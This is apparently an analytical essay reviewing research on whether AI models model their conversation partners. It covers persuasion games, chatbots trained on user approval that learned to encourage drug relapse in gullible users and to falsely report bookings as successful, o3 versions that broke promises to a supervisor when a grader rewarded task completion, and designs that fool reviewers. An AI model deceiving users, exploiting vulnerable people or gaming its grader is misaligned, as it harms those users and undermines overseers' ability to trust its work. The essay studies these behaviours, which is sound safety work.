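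If a persuader understood that the target's choice depends on the target's values, and noticed that it didn't know those values, it would see that it wasn't ready to disclose anything. But a persuader could understand all this and still plan badly.

The 2025 paper includes evidence of such a planning failure. In the hidden condition, o1-preview normally won about 20% of games. It won 60% after reading the record of a successful game, and 80% when the rules required it to choose on each turn between asking and disclosing. That is about as well as it did when the target's mind was revealed. Each variant used only 20 games. Both gave the model a strong hint that asking was worthwhile, but to win, it still had to find out about the particular target and use that information to choose the right facts. Asking was not enough by itself, since weaker models also asked more questions in these variants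 without winning more often.

In one game printed in the 2026 paper, o3 made a similar mistake. It opened by telling the bot that A would speed up development and raise public trust, that B would slow development, and that C would lower trust. This bot disliked both speed and trust, so all four facts counted against A. o3 didn't ask how the bot scored these effects until its fourth message, when it was too late to withhold those facts. When it learned that the bot also disliked safety, it claimed that A's reduction in safety was about three times as large as A's other effects, which would have made A the bot's best choice. The game specified no sizes, so o3 had made this up. It did fit this argument to what it had just learned about its target, though one game doesn't show how often this happens.

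The number of questions is also a poor measure of modelling because persuaders ask questions for reasons other than finding out what the target thinks. People asked the bot 3.4 questions a game in the revealed condition, when the answers were already on their screens. With role-players, o3 asked more questions when it was shown the target's mental states (2.2 a game) than when it wasn't (0.4).

Human targets also tell persuaders things without being asked. In two printed games, o3 hadn't asked the targets what they valued, but it used what they said. In one, a role-player said that she preferred proposal A for school lunches because it gave students more choice. o3 replied that too much choice leads to waste and less healthy meals, and she eventually switched to B. In the other, a target said that the health of the oceans mattered most to her, and o3 answered, "Then B is your ally".

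Moore and colleagues reply that volunteered information can't explain everything. If o3 had used it to pick the right facts, the same facts should have persuaded the bot, and they usually wouldn't have. This is a good argument about picking facts, but it doesn't cover the school lunch game, where o3 used the target's stated values to argue her out of them. The bot's values were fixed, so it would have ignored such an argument however well o3 understood its target.

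The bot was also an unusual partner because it said nothing about itself unless asked. People who are trying to agree usually say what is on their minds, and language models learn from many such conversations. The bot's values could also be very odd. In one game it disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness, so a persuader that assumed ordinary human values would have opened that game by presenting the wrong facts. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that planning limits, memory limits or a mismatch with such an uncooperative partner could also have produced their results.

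In the hidden condition of the second experiment, human persuaders' messages would have moved the bot in only 2% of games, the same as o3's. People had shown against the bot that they could find out what a target wanted and use it, but they mostly didn't try with human targets. If we don't infer from this that people lack models of each other, we can't infer from the same evidence that o3 lacks a model of its target. The argument that it does has to rest on the hidden games with the bot.

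Consistent wins in those games would have been more informative than losses. Different targets need different facts, so a persuader that wins much more often than chance must have information about its target, as in Nayebi's theorem. A persuader that loses may lack that information, fail to use it, or have ruined its chances before getting it.

### How much the human games can bear

The experiments with human targets were also small. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice, before any messages, didn't fit the values the researchers had assigned or estimated. In the second experiment this removed 182 of 413 games, and they dropped another 47 that nobody finished. In the third it removed 224 of 422. o3's 94% result comes from 17 wins in 18 games, out of 83 that the players completed.

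The exclusions depended on choices that targets made before the conversation, so they can't have removed games just because persuasion failed. But they left too few games to compare o3 with people in the hidden condition, where its lead over them could easily be due to chance in both experiments. The evidence for o3's lead in the revealed condition is stronger. When the researchers restored the excluded games, the difference between o3's hidden and revealed results in the third experiment was no longer statistically significant. In every analysis, o3 persuaded people more often than random disclosure would have persuaded the bot.

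### Personal details and the number of claims

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have succeeded by flooding the conversation with information. Their data offer little support for this. In the second experiment, persuaders who disclosed more facts did not clearly win more often, after allowing for whether the persuader was o3 or a person, and longer messages went with fewer wins. But there were only nine facts to disclose, which limited how much information persuaders could give.

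In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. Most of the participants talked to a model that was trying to change their view on a political issue. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale. In some conversations, the model had personal information, such as the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, gender and politics. In the journal version, opinions changed by an average of 8.5 points without this information, and having it added an average of 0.43 points. No method of personalising added more than one point.

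Telling the model to provide facts and evidence helped much more, adding 2.29 points compared with an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. The model was less persuasive than under that simple instruction when told to use deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences, or moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of the listener's moral values. These two methods seem to depend most on knowing the listener. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

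Newer models are still persuasive, and much of their advantage over people seems to come from how much they write. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to human message length and speed.

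This experiment is better evidence than the correlation with claims because the researchers changed the length and speed themselves. But it explains the AI's lead, not its whole effect, since the slowed AI still moved opinions by almost ten points, as the coached debaters did. Choosing good arguments must account for some of that, and a persuader could choose them using knowledge of people in general, of the listener, or both.

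The small effect of personal information doesn't settle which. Even without a profile, the model could learn about the person from what they wrote over an average of seven exchanges. So the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation, not what the model gains from all it knows about the listener. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model did. Some of this difference could be because the model answered each person's objections, and some because a conversation has room for more claims.

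Other studies of personalisation have had mixed results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four experiments by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the reader were more persuasive than generic ones. It also describes a study by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. The persuader and the information both differed, so that comparison can't show how much the information contributed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) points out that large studies have found little benefit from personal targeting when the generic prompt was already strong. Differences in prompt strength may explain some of the disagreement, since a profile has more to add to a weak message.

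### A model of people and a model of this person

A persuader can have a model of people in general without having a model of the person it is talking to. The general model describes how people tend to think and respond, and it stays the same whoever the partner is. It might predict, for example, that a statistic will persuade more people than a slogan. A model of a particular person contains information that differs between partners, such as that she cares about the oceans and hasn't heard about the turbines. Only the second kind is a partner model in the sense used so far. A persuader that gives everyone the same speech may have a good model of people, but it isn't adapting to its partner.

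In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to a model of people in general. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. Before each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and this predictor picked one. With two open models, this made persuasion 2.32 points more effective. The predictor could read the conversation so far, so it may also have picked up something about the individual, but it gained little from a personal profile. Training on users' reactions can, however, also teach a model to single out particular users.

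The distinction helps to explain the games with the bot, where general knowledge of people was useless or even harmful because the bot's values followed no human pattern. That knowledge became useful in the third experiment, where targets had real values and could respond to familiar arguments. The distinction explains less about the second experiment. Role-players there also had assigned values, but they could still be obliging or accept a clever argument.

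There is some evidence that o3 could also use information about an individual. When it could see what a role-player knew and liked, the share of its games that would have won over the bot rose from 2% (about one of 43) to 17% (about six of 35). Since the bot responded only to the right facts, o3 must have chosen facts that suited the target more often. The increase was much larger in the first experiment, where o3 went from 6% to 65%. GPT-5.4 improved in a similar way at hide-and-seek.

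Researchers can check whether a message depends on the individual by giving the persuader the wrong person's details. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) did something like this with appeals for donations. Appeals written for somebody else raised less money than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one, so the models did use the personal details. Moore and colleagues could run the same check by showing o3 a false account of the target's likes in the revealed condition. If o3 relied on the account, it should disclose the facts that would suit a person with those likes.

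Predicting how an individual will respond is still difficult for language models. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice. In many of the conversations, the AI had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to spend more money. Other models then tried to predict how far each person's belief had shifted. Their predictions correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the variation. Even that accuracy could come partly from knowing which topics people usually change their minds about.

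### Changing beliefs without talking

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests models without any conversation. The models have to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room. For example, to make Liam believe that a clock is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, a model can bring him into the kitchen while the clock is there, send him out, and then move the clock to the lobby. Harder tasks concern what one character thinks another believes, or require the model to create up to three such beliefs at once.

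GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants, who were 40 online workers who had passed two easy versions of the task. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the same beliefs came about, and asked the models questions about it. On tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly more than 80% of the time, but brought about the beliefs only 34% to 48% of the time. This resembles the gap that Riemer and colleagues found between predicting a partner and acting on the prediction. GPT-5 had no such gap, scoring 77% on the questions and 80% on the actions.

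Quillien and Taylor-Davies's two-valued observer couldn't do these tasks, because it couldn't represent Liam's false belief. A planner that recorded what each character last saw would succeed at the simpler tasks, and such a record is close to a record of beliefs. But a model could also reread the list of events each time and apply the rule that people believe what they last saw, without ever forming a distinct state for Liam's belief.

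Slater and colleagues say that their results don't show which process the models used, and that the models may have used shortcuts. They note that the models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base, which may mean that the models relied partly on associations between words. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-5. Its success on false-belief tasks typically varied by about four percentage points between settings, compared with two for people, and much of that variation could be chance because each setting had only 88 such tasks.

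The characters were also much easier partners than people. They went wherever the model sent them, did nothing on their own and had no values to discover. The model also knew everything each of them had seen, so the tasks resemble Moore and colleagues' revealed condition, where o3 already did well. The results show that GPT-5, a later model, can plan several steps towards a false belief. If it also failed in the hidden condition, a general inability to plan would therefore be a less convincing explanation. The tasks didn't test whether GPT-5 would ask a stranger what he wanted before starting to argue.

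## Models trained on user approval that learned whom to mislead

The persuaders that Moore and colleagues tested had one conversation with each target and no practice at the game. Training gives a model thousands of attempts, and a model that learns from its users' approval can learn which of them to mislead. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Companies are interested in training on approval because users give thumbs-up ratings for free, while other raters have to be paid.

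Williams and colleagues simulated the users and repeated the same cycle many times.

1. The model replies to users whose situations another language model has written in advance.
2. A simulated user, in most settings played by an unaltered copy of the same small model, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
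4. They adjust the model to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.
5. The adjusted model talks to new users, and the cycle continues until the ratings stop rising.

There were four settings. In the first, the model was a therapy chatbot, and users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as gambling or taking drugs. In the second, it booked flights, hotels and tickets, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and in the fourth, they asked slanted political questions.

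The original model was almost entirely harmless in most of these settings, but within a few cycles it began to encourage relapses and thefts, tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. Sometimes it avoided admitting a failed booking by talking the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned similar behaviour.

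### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user of the therapy chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. Real users would not all do this, so the researchers divided the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes on the user's age, job, history and character. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

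Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

The researchers also showed the same user twice to a model trained with 10% gameable users, changing only the user's character traits. Pedro, a restaurant owner, had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him that he needed the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise or meditation. Even when the notes contained only character traits, the model recommended methamphetamine to a user described as overly dependent on the chatbot who had never tried the drug.

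Williams and colleagues worried that calling a user gullible came too close to telling the model whom to exploit, so they repeated the experiment with other differences between the two groups and made half of the users gameable.

| What distinguished gameable users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A liking for red things, where other users liked blue | To target them, faster than with notes about gullibility |
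| Clear signs in their first message, with no notes | To target them, again faster |
| Faint signs in their first message, with no notes | To target them if it had two turns, but it struggled with one |
| Nothing until they replied | To behave harmfully in 75% of their conversations and 20% of other users' |

Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect the change. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, even models trained only with gameable users often scored about the same as before, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. We should expect this, because the test questions don't include notes about dependent users. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the therapy chatbot's scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harm.

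### How approval can build the link

Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that always gives sound advice averages 7.92, and a model that encourages only the gameable users averages 8.02. So learning to tell users apart raises the average rating by only 0.1 points.

But the training compares individual conversations, and with a gameable user the difference is five points. Suppose the model starts by encouraging 5% of users in each group because its replies vary at random. When the notes suggest dependence, encouraging replies are often among the best-rated, so each training cycle makes them more likely after similar notes. If each cycle doubles the odds, the model encourages 63% of gameable users after five cycles and 93% after eight. With other users, encouraging replies are among the worst-rated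 and become rarer. Reward alone can therefore strengthen a rule of agreeing when the notes show signs of dependence, without requiring the model to predict what anyone believes.

The model still has to recognise the signs, and because the notes differed from user to user, it had to treat "follows suggestions without questioning" and "sees the therapist's words as absolute truth" as similar. It probably has some internal state that responds to many such descriptions, and may have had one before this training. But the experiment with mixed users measured only one response, encouragement of the harmful habit, so the experiment can't show that this state is an intervening variable.

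The experiment with colours shows that the cue need not be related to gullibility. The model had to recognise what a red armband and a red stethoscope cover had in common, but liking red has no bearing on how easily someone is misled. Williams and colleagues suggest that the model learned more slowly from notes about gullibility because those notes made it more careful at first. If so, the model already treated gullible people more carefully before the training, and the training reversed that difference.

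The researchers also asked a trained model to reason in writing before it replied. In one case it wrote that its aim was "to further exploit Micah's vulnerabilities", which sounds like a plan based on a model of the user. Much more often, it wrote that the harmful advice was for the user's own good, even when, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. Once it misread those notes to mean that he would die without the drug. These explanations are poor evidence of what produced the advice, because the researchers had repeatedly pressed the model for its motives in the prompt and its training had included no written reasoning.

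Editing the model's internal state would provide better evidence. Probes can detect some user traits in the activity of chat models, so researchers could look for a state that represents gullibility and change it without changing the notes. If the chat model has a separable model of its partner, the edit should affect more than its encouragement of bad habits. For example, it might also make the chat model more likely to lie to that user about a booking.

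A simpler test would be to put the therapy chatbot in the booking setting, with the same kinds of notes, and see whether it lied mainly to dependent users. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained to give advice on harmful choices also lied about bookings, so bad behaviour can carry over. But every user in that training rewarded harm, so the model was not rewarded for distinguishing between users.

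Showing that the model represents what the user will believe would require a different test. The booking lies may show that the model knew users couldn't see the error, but the tool had failed every time in training, so the model could also have learned to say "you're booked" while ignoring the error. Researchers could let some users see the error message, without training the model further. If the model lies because users won't find out, it should admit the failure to these users, but if it has only learned to answer booking requests with "you're booked", it will lie to them too.

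Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two families of open models on guessing games and stock trading, and found that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. This makes the booking test worth running, but it doesn't show how the booking model would do.

### Real users and later models

In all four settings, simulated users supplied the ratings, and the researchers' prompts determined what those users liked. In the therapy experiments, the researchers also chose to make users who showed signs of dependence like harmful encouragement. Real dependent people might show fewer signs or rate bad advice poorly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their settings were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They aimed to show that targeting can emerge, not how often it would.

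The work on targeting, which Carroll co-led, cited a study by Wen and others, in which people judged the work of trained models, as support from real humans. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined that study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the training software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer to about 87% of the questions. When they gave a newer model the full stories, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72% and did not teach it to mislead. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they still think that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead users. But the study by Wen and others no longer offers much support for the simulated results.

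There is better evidence that real user approval can reward the wrong things. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably contributed. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and trial users had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The problem was noticeable across the user base, and nothing suggests that the model had singled out a vulnerable minority.

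In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average. So some users reward replies that may harm them. These data don't show whether training on the ratings would teach a model to identify those users.

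A model can also target vulnerable people because someone has given it a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 models played customer-service assistants with hidden instructions to promote the option they would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen followed the instructions, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The fifteenth, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

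The researchers compared messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Across the nine open models, a direct instruction increased the use of the customer's situation as a sales argument, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. But customers who said they didn't understand the product fared slightly better than those who said they did. If the models had been picking the people who were easiest to mislead, the customers who didn't understand should have fared worse. The models may have used whatever in the message could serve as a sales argument, sometimes even when the argument made no sense. For example, one assistant urged a customer who was short of money to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund.

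### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these experiments changed a model's beliefs about its partner while keeping the conversation the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different partner, the automated grader that scores a model's work during training. It tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single training run, all without safety training, to see whether they followed what the grader rewarded or what users and developers wanted. The two usually coincide, so we can't tell from ordinary behaviour which one a model follows.

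They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described a model acting on them. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If the first used double quotation marks much more often than the second, it was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

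The researchers needed the second party because a model that had learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing and comply to please them. They also tested two other coding-style choices and set the grader against users and an invented European law, as well as against OpenAI's leadership. On average, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

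They then gave an early and a late version of the model conflicting beliefs about honesty. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
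|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A link from "tool needed" to "break the promise" would not explain the late version's results, because the task was the same in both conditions. Nor would familiarity with an idea, since both copies had read about honesty and about finishing tasks. The copies differed in what they had read about who wanted honesty and who wanted finished tasks. No reward had taught the model to act on its new belief, so it must have combined the belief with an existing tendency to do what the grader rewards. This is much better evidence of behaviour that depends on a belief about a partner than the therapy chatbot provides.

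This evidence is still behavioural. The extra training changed the network's weights, possibly in unintended ways, and the researchers did not locate the belief inside the network. They studied only one training run of o3. When they checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, it usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues also cite tests by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Those tests are closer to the edit that would reveal a separable partner model.

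The belief in these experiments was about what the grader rewards, which need not involve a mind. The supervisor might be deceived, but the researchers did not vary what the supervisor knew or could find out.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, notes that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward. The therapy chatbot's targeting could be such a habit, and their method could help test this. Researchers could train the chatbot on documents saying that dependent people resent encouragement and give it low ratings. If the chatbot then gave those people sound advice, its earlier behaviour probably depended on a belief about what they liked. If it kept encouraging them, it may have only a habit, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs.

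### Manipulation and deception, with and without intent

Whether such a habit counts as manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises the existing definitions around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The therapy chatbot had an incentive to influence gameable users, its advice was harmful, and it didn't tell them it would have advised other people differently.

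Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They want to exclude harm that happens by chance. The chatbot's targeting is too systematic to be chance, but a learned link involves no planning when the chatbot replies. Susser and others define manipulation as intentional, so they would not count such a link. Baron requires only that the manipulator intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about the means, while Kenton and others do not require intent.

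Carroll and colleagues also suggest a behavioural test. If a system changes what it does to keep its influence over a person, its behaviour looks planned. The late version of o3 did something similar when it changed its behaviour to fit a new belief about what earned reward, although it was targeting a grader's score rather than a person's mind. The experiment with documents about dependent people would test the therapy chatbot in a similar way.

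Definitions of deception differ in much the same way. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) says that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate representation of the truth. The booking model may meet neither condition, because it could have learned its lie without registering that the booking had failed.

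Functional definitions are based on effects instead. Shkolnikov quotes one by Park and others, who define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, an AI can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own. The booking model easily meets it. *AI Deception* (2025) defends a functional definition because researchers can apply it without first showing that a model has mental states, but concedes that the basic version is less suited to deception that adapts as the listener's beliefs change.

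Ward and others' definition of deception seems to require intent. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) presents it, the deceiver must intentionally cause the target's decision or action, the target must believe something false, and the deceiver must not believe it. The paper adapts the definition to algorithms by replacing belief with acting as though something is true, which makes the last condition testable. If the booking model told a customer that his room was reserved but told the hotel's staff that the reservation had failed, it would not be acting as though the room was reserved.

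Shkolnikov objects to judging deception by results alone. He imagines a program that flips one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, but nothing in the program chooses the lie for its effect on anyone. The booking model falls between this program and a human liar. Training selected its lie because users who believed it gave better ratings, but the model may contain nothing about the lie's effect on users. Similarly, a harmless fly can have wasp-like markings because they fool birds, without knowing anything about what birds believe.

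Even without intent behind it, the behaviour isn't easy to remove. Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to put users off booking instead. The filter had removed the lies but let through many of the subtler replies, which still earned good ratings. The change therefore need not mean that the model had found a way around the filter.

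## Which sense of modelling humans the case for avoiding it needs

An AI system can mislead people out of a learned habit or because it has predicted what they will believe. The difference matters for the proposal to build advanced AI without human models, because removing a system's ability to predict people might leave the habit in place.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for this proposal in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). The paper is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They wanted more researchers to work on designs without human models, but they didn't call for a ban on such models, and they said their arguments were not meant to be decisive.

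### A model of approval

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from procedures for evaluating it, such as asking whether they approve of something or whether it looks good to them in the time available. A human model, in their sense, captures such a procedure. Their example is a program that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes.

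A predictor of approval can describe people in general, so it is not the same as a separable partner model. It can also be separate from the finished system. Developers often train a chat model using a reward model, a second program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then leave the reward model out of the product. Their design uses a human model, but the chat model itself may not contain one.

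Elsewhere in the essay, Kumar and Garrabrant use the term more loosely to mean whatever a system has learned about people. They warn that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. So their arguments don't all concern the same kind of model.

### Audits that lose their independence

Their first argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose developers want an advanced AI to design a new city's transit system. They test it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the AI had produced them without modelling humans. If it has learned what people approve of, its designs may only look good, and reviewers will struggle to tell because they apply the standards the AI has learned to satisfy. Similarly, a high exam mark is weaker evidence that a student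 knows the subject if she prepared by studying past papers.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they approve 450 good ones and 100 bad ones, so an approved design is good 82% of the time. Now suppose that the bad designs become more convincing and reviewers approve 80% of them. They approve 450 good designs and 400 bad ones, and an approved design is good only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than picking at random. In general, the chance that an approved design is good is

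pg / (pg + (1 − p)b),

where *p* is the share of designs that are good, *g* is the share of good designs that reviewers approve, and *b* is the share of bad designs that they approve.

The formula doesn't depend on why *b* rose. The AI may represent its reviewers, predict what they will overlook and design accordingly. Or the developers may have kept whichever versions of the AI won approval, and ended up with one whose flaws reviewers happen to miss. If *b* is 80% in both cases, approval is equally weak evidence in both.

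Kumar and Garrabrant themselves describe the second possibility, which they call outer-loop optimisation. When reviewers notice a flaw in a design, the developers reject the design and change the system that produced it. The developers keep the system if reviewers miss the flaw, so many rounds of review favour systems that fool the reviewers, even if none of the systems models humans.

Suppose one in ten versions of the AI makes subtle mistakes, and reviewers approve 80% of its bad designs. The other versions make obvious mistakes, and reviewers approve only 20% of their bad designs. Half of every version's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of those. Reviewers then approve 85% of all designs from a version that makes subtle mistakes and 55% from any other version. If the developers keep only the versions whose first five designs all win approval, about half of the remaining versions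 will be ones that make subtle mistakes. If they require ten approvals in a row, about 90% will be.

Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker and less worrying than the pressure within a system that uses a human model. Developers can review and rebuild a system only so often, whereas a system that optimises for predicted approval selects for it far more often. This is a good reason to be wary of training on approval, but it concerns how often something selects for approval, not whether the finished system represents anyone.

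Carroll and colleagues have a similar worry about recommender systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. Even if a system optimises only for short-term results, the company that keeps retraining and adjusting it may gradually favour versions that manipulate users over longer periods, because they are more profitable.

A programming experiment shows something close to the audit problem with real reviewers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. No person judged the programs during training. Afterwards, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could write their own tests. They approved 29.6% of wrong programs from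 the original model and 47.9% from the trained one. If half of all programs were right and reviewers approved 90% of those, the share of approved programs that were right would fall from 75% to 65%.

The programming task did not use the shortened stories that undermined this study's reading task. Its two tests took the place of human judgement and agreed with a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer did. In the broad sense, then, they were a human model. But they contained no psychology, and the trained model may only have learned to write programs that work on easy inputs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models' mistakes fooled reviewers far less often.

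The audit argument therefore requires only that a system's outputs share information with its reviewers' judgement. A separable model of the reviewers could still make the problem worse. If the city hired a new auditor with different interests, an AI that could learn about her and predict what she would miss might adapt to her straight away. If the AI's flaws had merely happened to escape earlier reviewers, it would not adapt, and she might find them.

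### Planned deceptions and misleading habits

Kumar and Garrabrant extend the argument to anything else an AI might do that people might disapprove of, such as breaking into secure computers, hiding its activities or manipulating its developers. They say a good psychological model would make all of this easier, because the AI could work out what mistakes people might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would react. This argument depends on the AI being able to predict people, especially their mistakes.

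Some kinds of manipulation need that ability much more than others. Suppose the transit AI is trying to hide a cost overrun from a particular engineer. She wrongly believes that the tunnel survey is complete, and she usually reads the summary and one appendix. The AI can't rely on trial and error, because one failure would make her suspicious. It would have to predict which appendix she will open, what she will conclude from it and whether she will ask a colleague. This plausibly requires predicting her beliefs, including the false one about the survey.

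A network could make even this prediction without a separable model, though such a model would probably help it deceive many different people in unfamiliar situations.

A misleading habit requires much less. The AI might put unwelcome costs in the last appendix only because reviewers approved earlier designs that did so. The therapy chatbot that misled only the 2% of users who rewarded it may have worked this way. OpenAI's o3 also persuaded many people without first asking what they valued.

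Training on approval can reward a model for using such habits with everyone, not just a vulnerable few. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on human preferences, over 80% of its replies received the top rating, a large increase. On one set of tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Imitation is another source. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models could learn to copy the manipulation in novels, which can be too subtle to filter out.

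A system without a model of its partner would probably be worse at planning a new way to deceive a particular person, but it could still learn habits that mislead people.

### Whether closeness proves too much

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". They mean that a system that models people accurately differs only slightly from one that uses its model to manipulate them, so a modest error in building the first might produce the second.

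*HumanLLM* (2026) lends this some support. It describes models trained to reproduce human patterns of thought, including conformity and obedience to authority, and advises against using them for automated negotiation or political messaging. This is a warning, not an experimental result, but the concern is reasonable because learning how people give in to authority helps a model play a character who does so and could also help it pressure a user.

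Critics object that the claim about closeness also covers programs that are not close to doing harm. One critic imagines a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can concentrate on those. A criminal might find the predictions useful too, but nobody would say the program was a few bugs away from committing a crime that detectives couldn't solve.

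The obvious reply is that the program can only print a number, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about systems that can act on the information they have. A chatbot that can predict which explanation a customer will understand can use the same prediction to pick one that will confuse him. This reply works, but it means the danger depends on the system's abilities and aims as well as on its model of humans.

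Garrabrant explained closeness differently two years later, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He had come to think that the best reason to avoid human models was to make AI easier to oversee. He thought that after years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people meant to help or manipulate them. Inspectors could at least check whether a system followed a rule against thinking about people at all.

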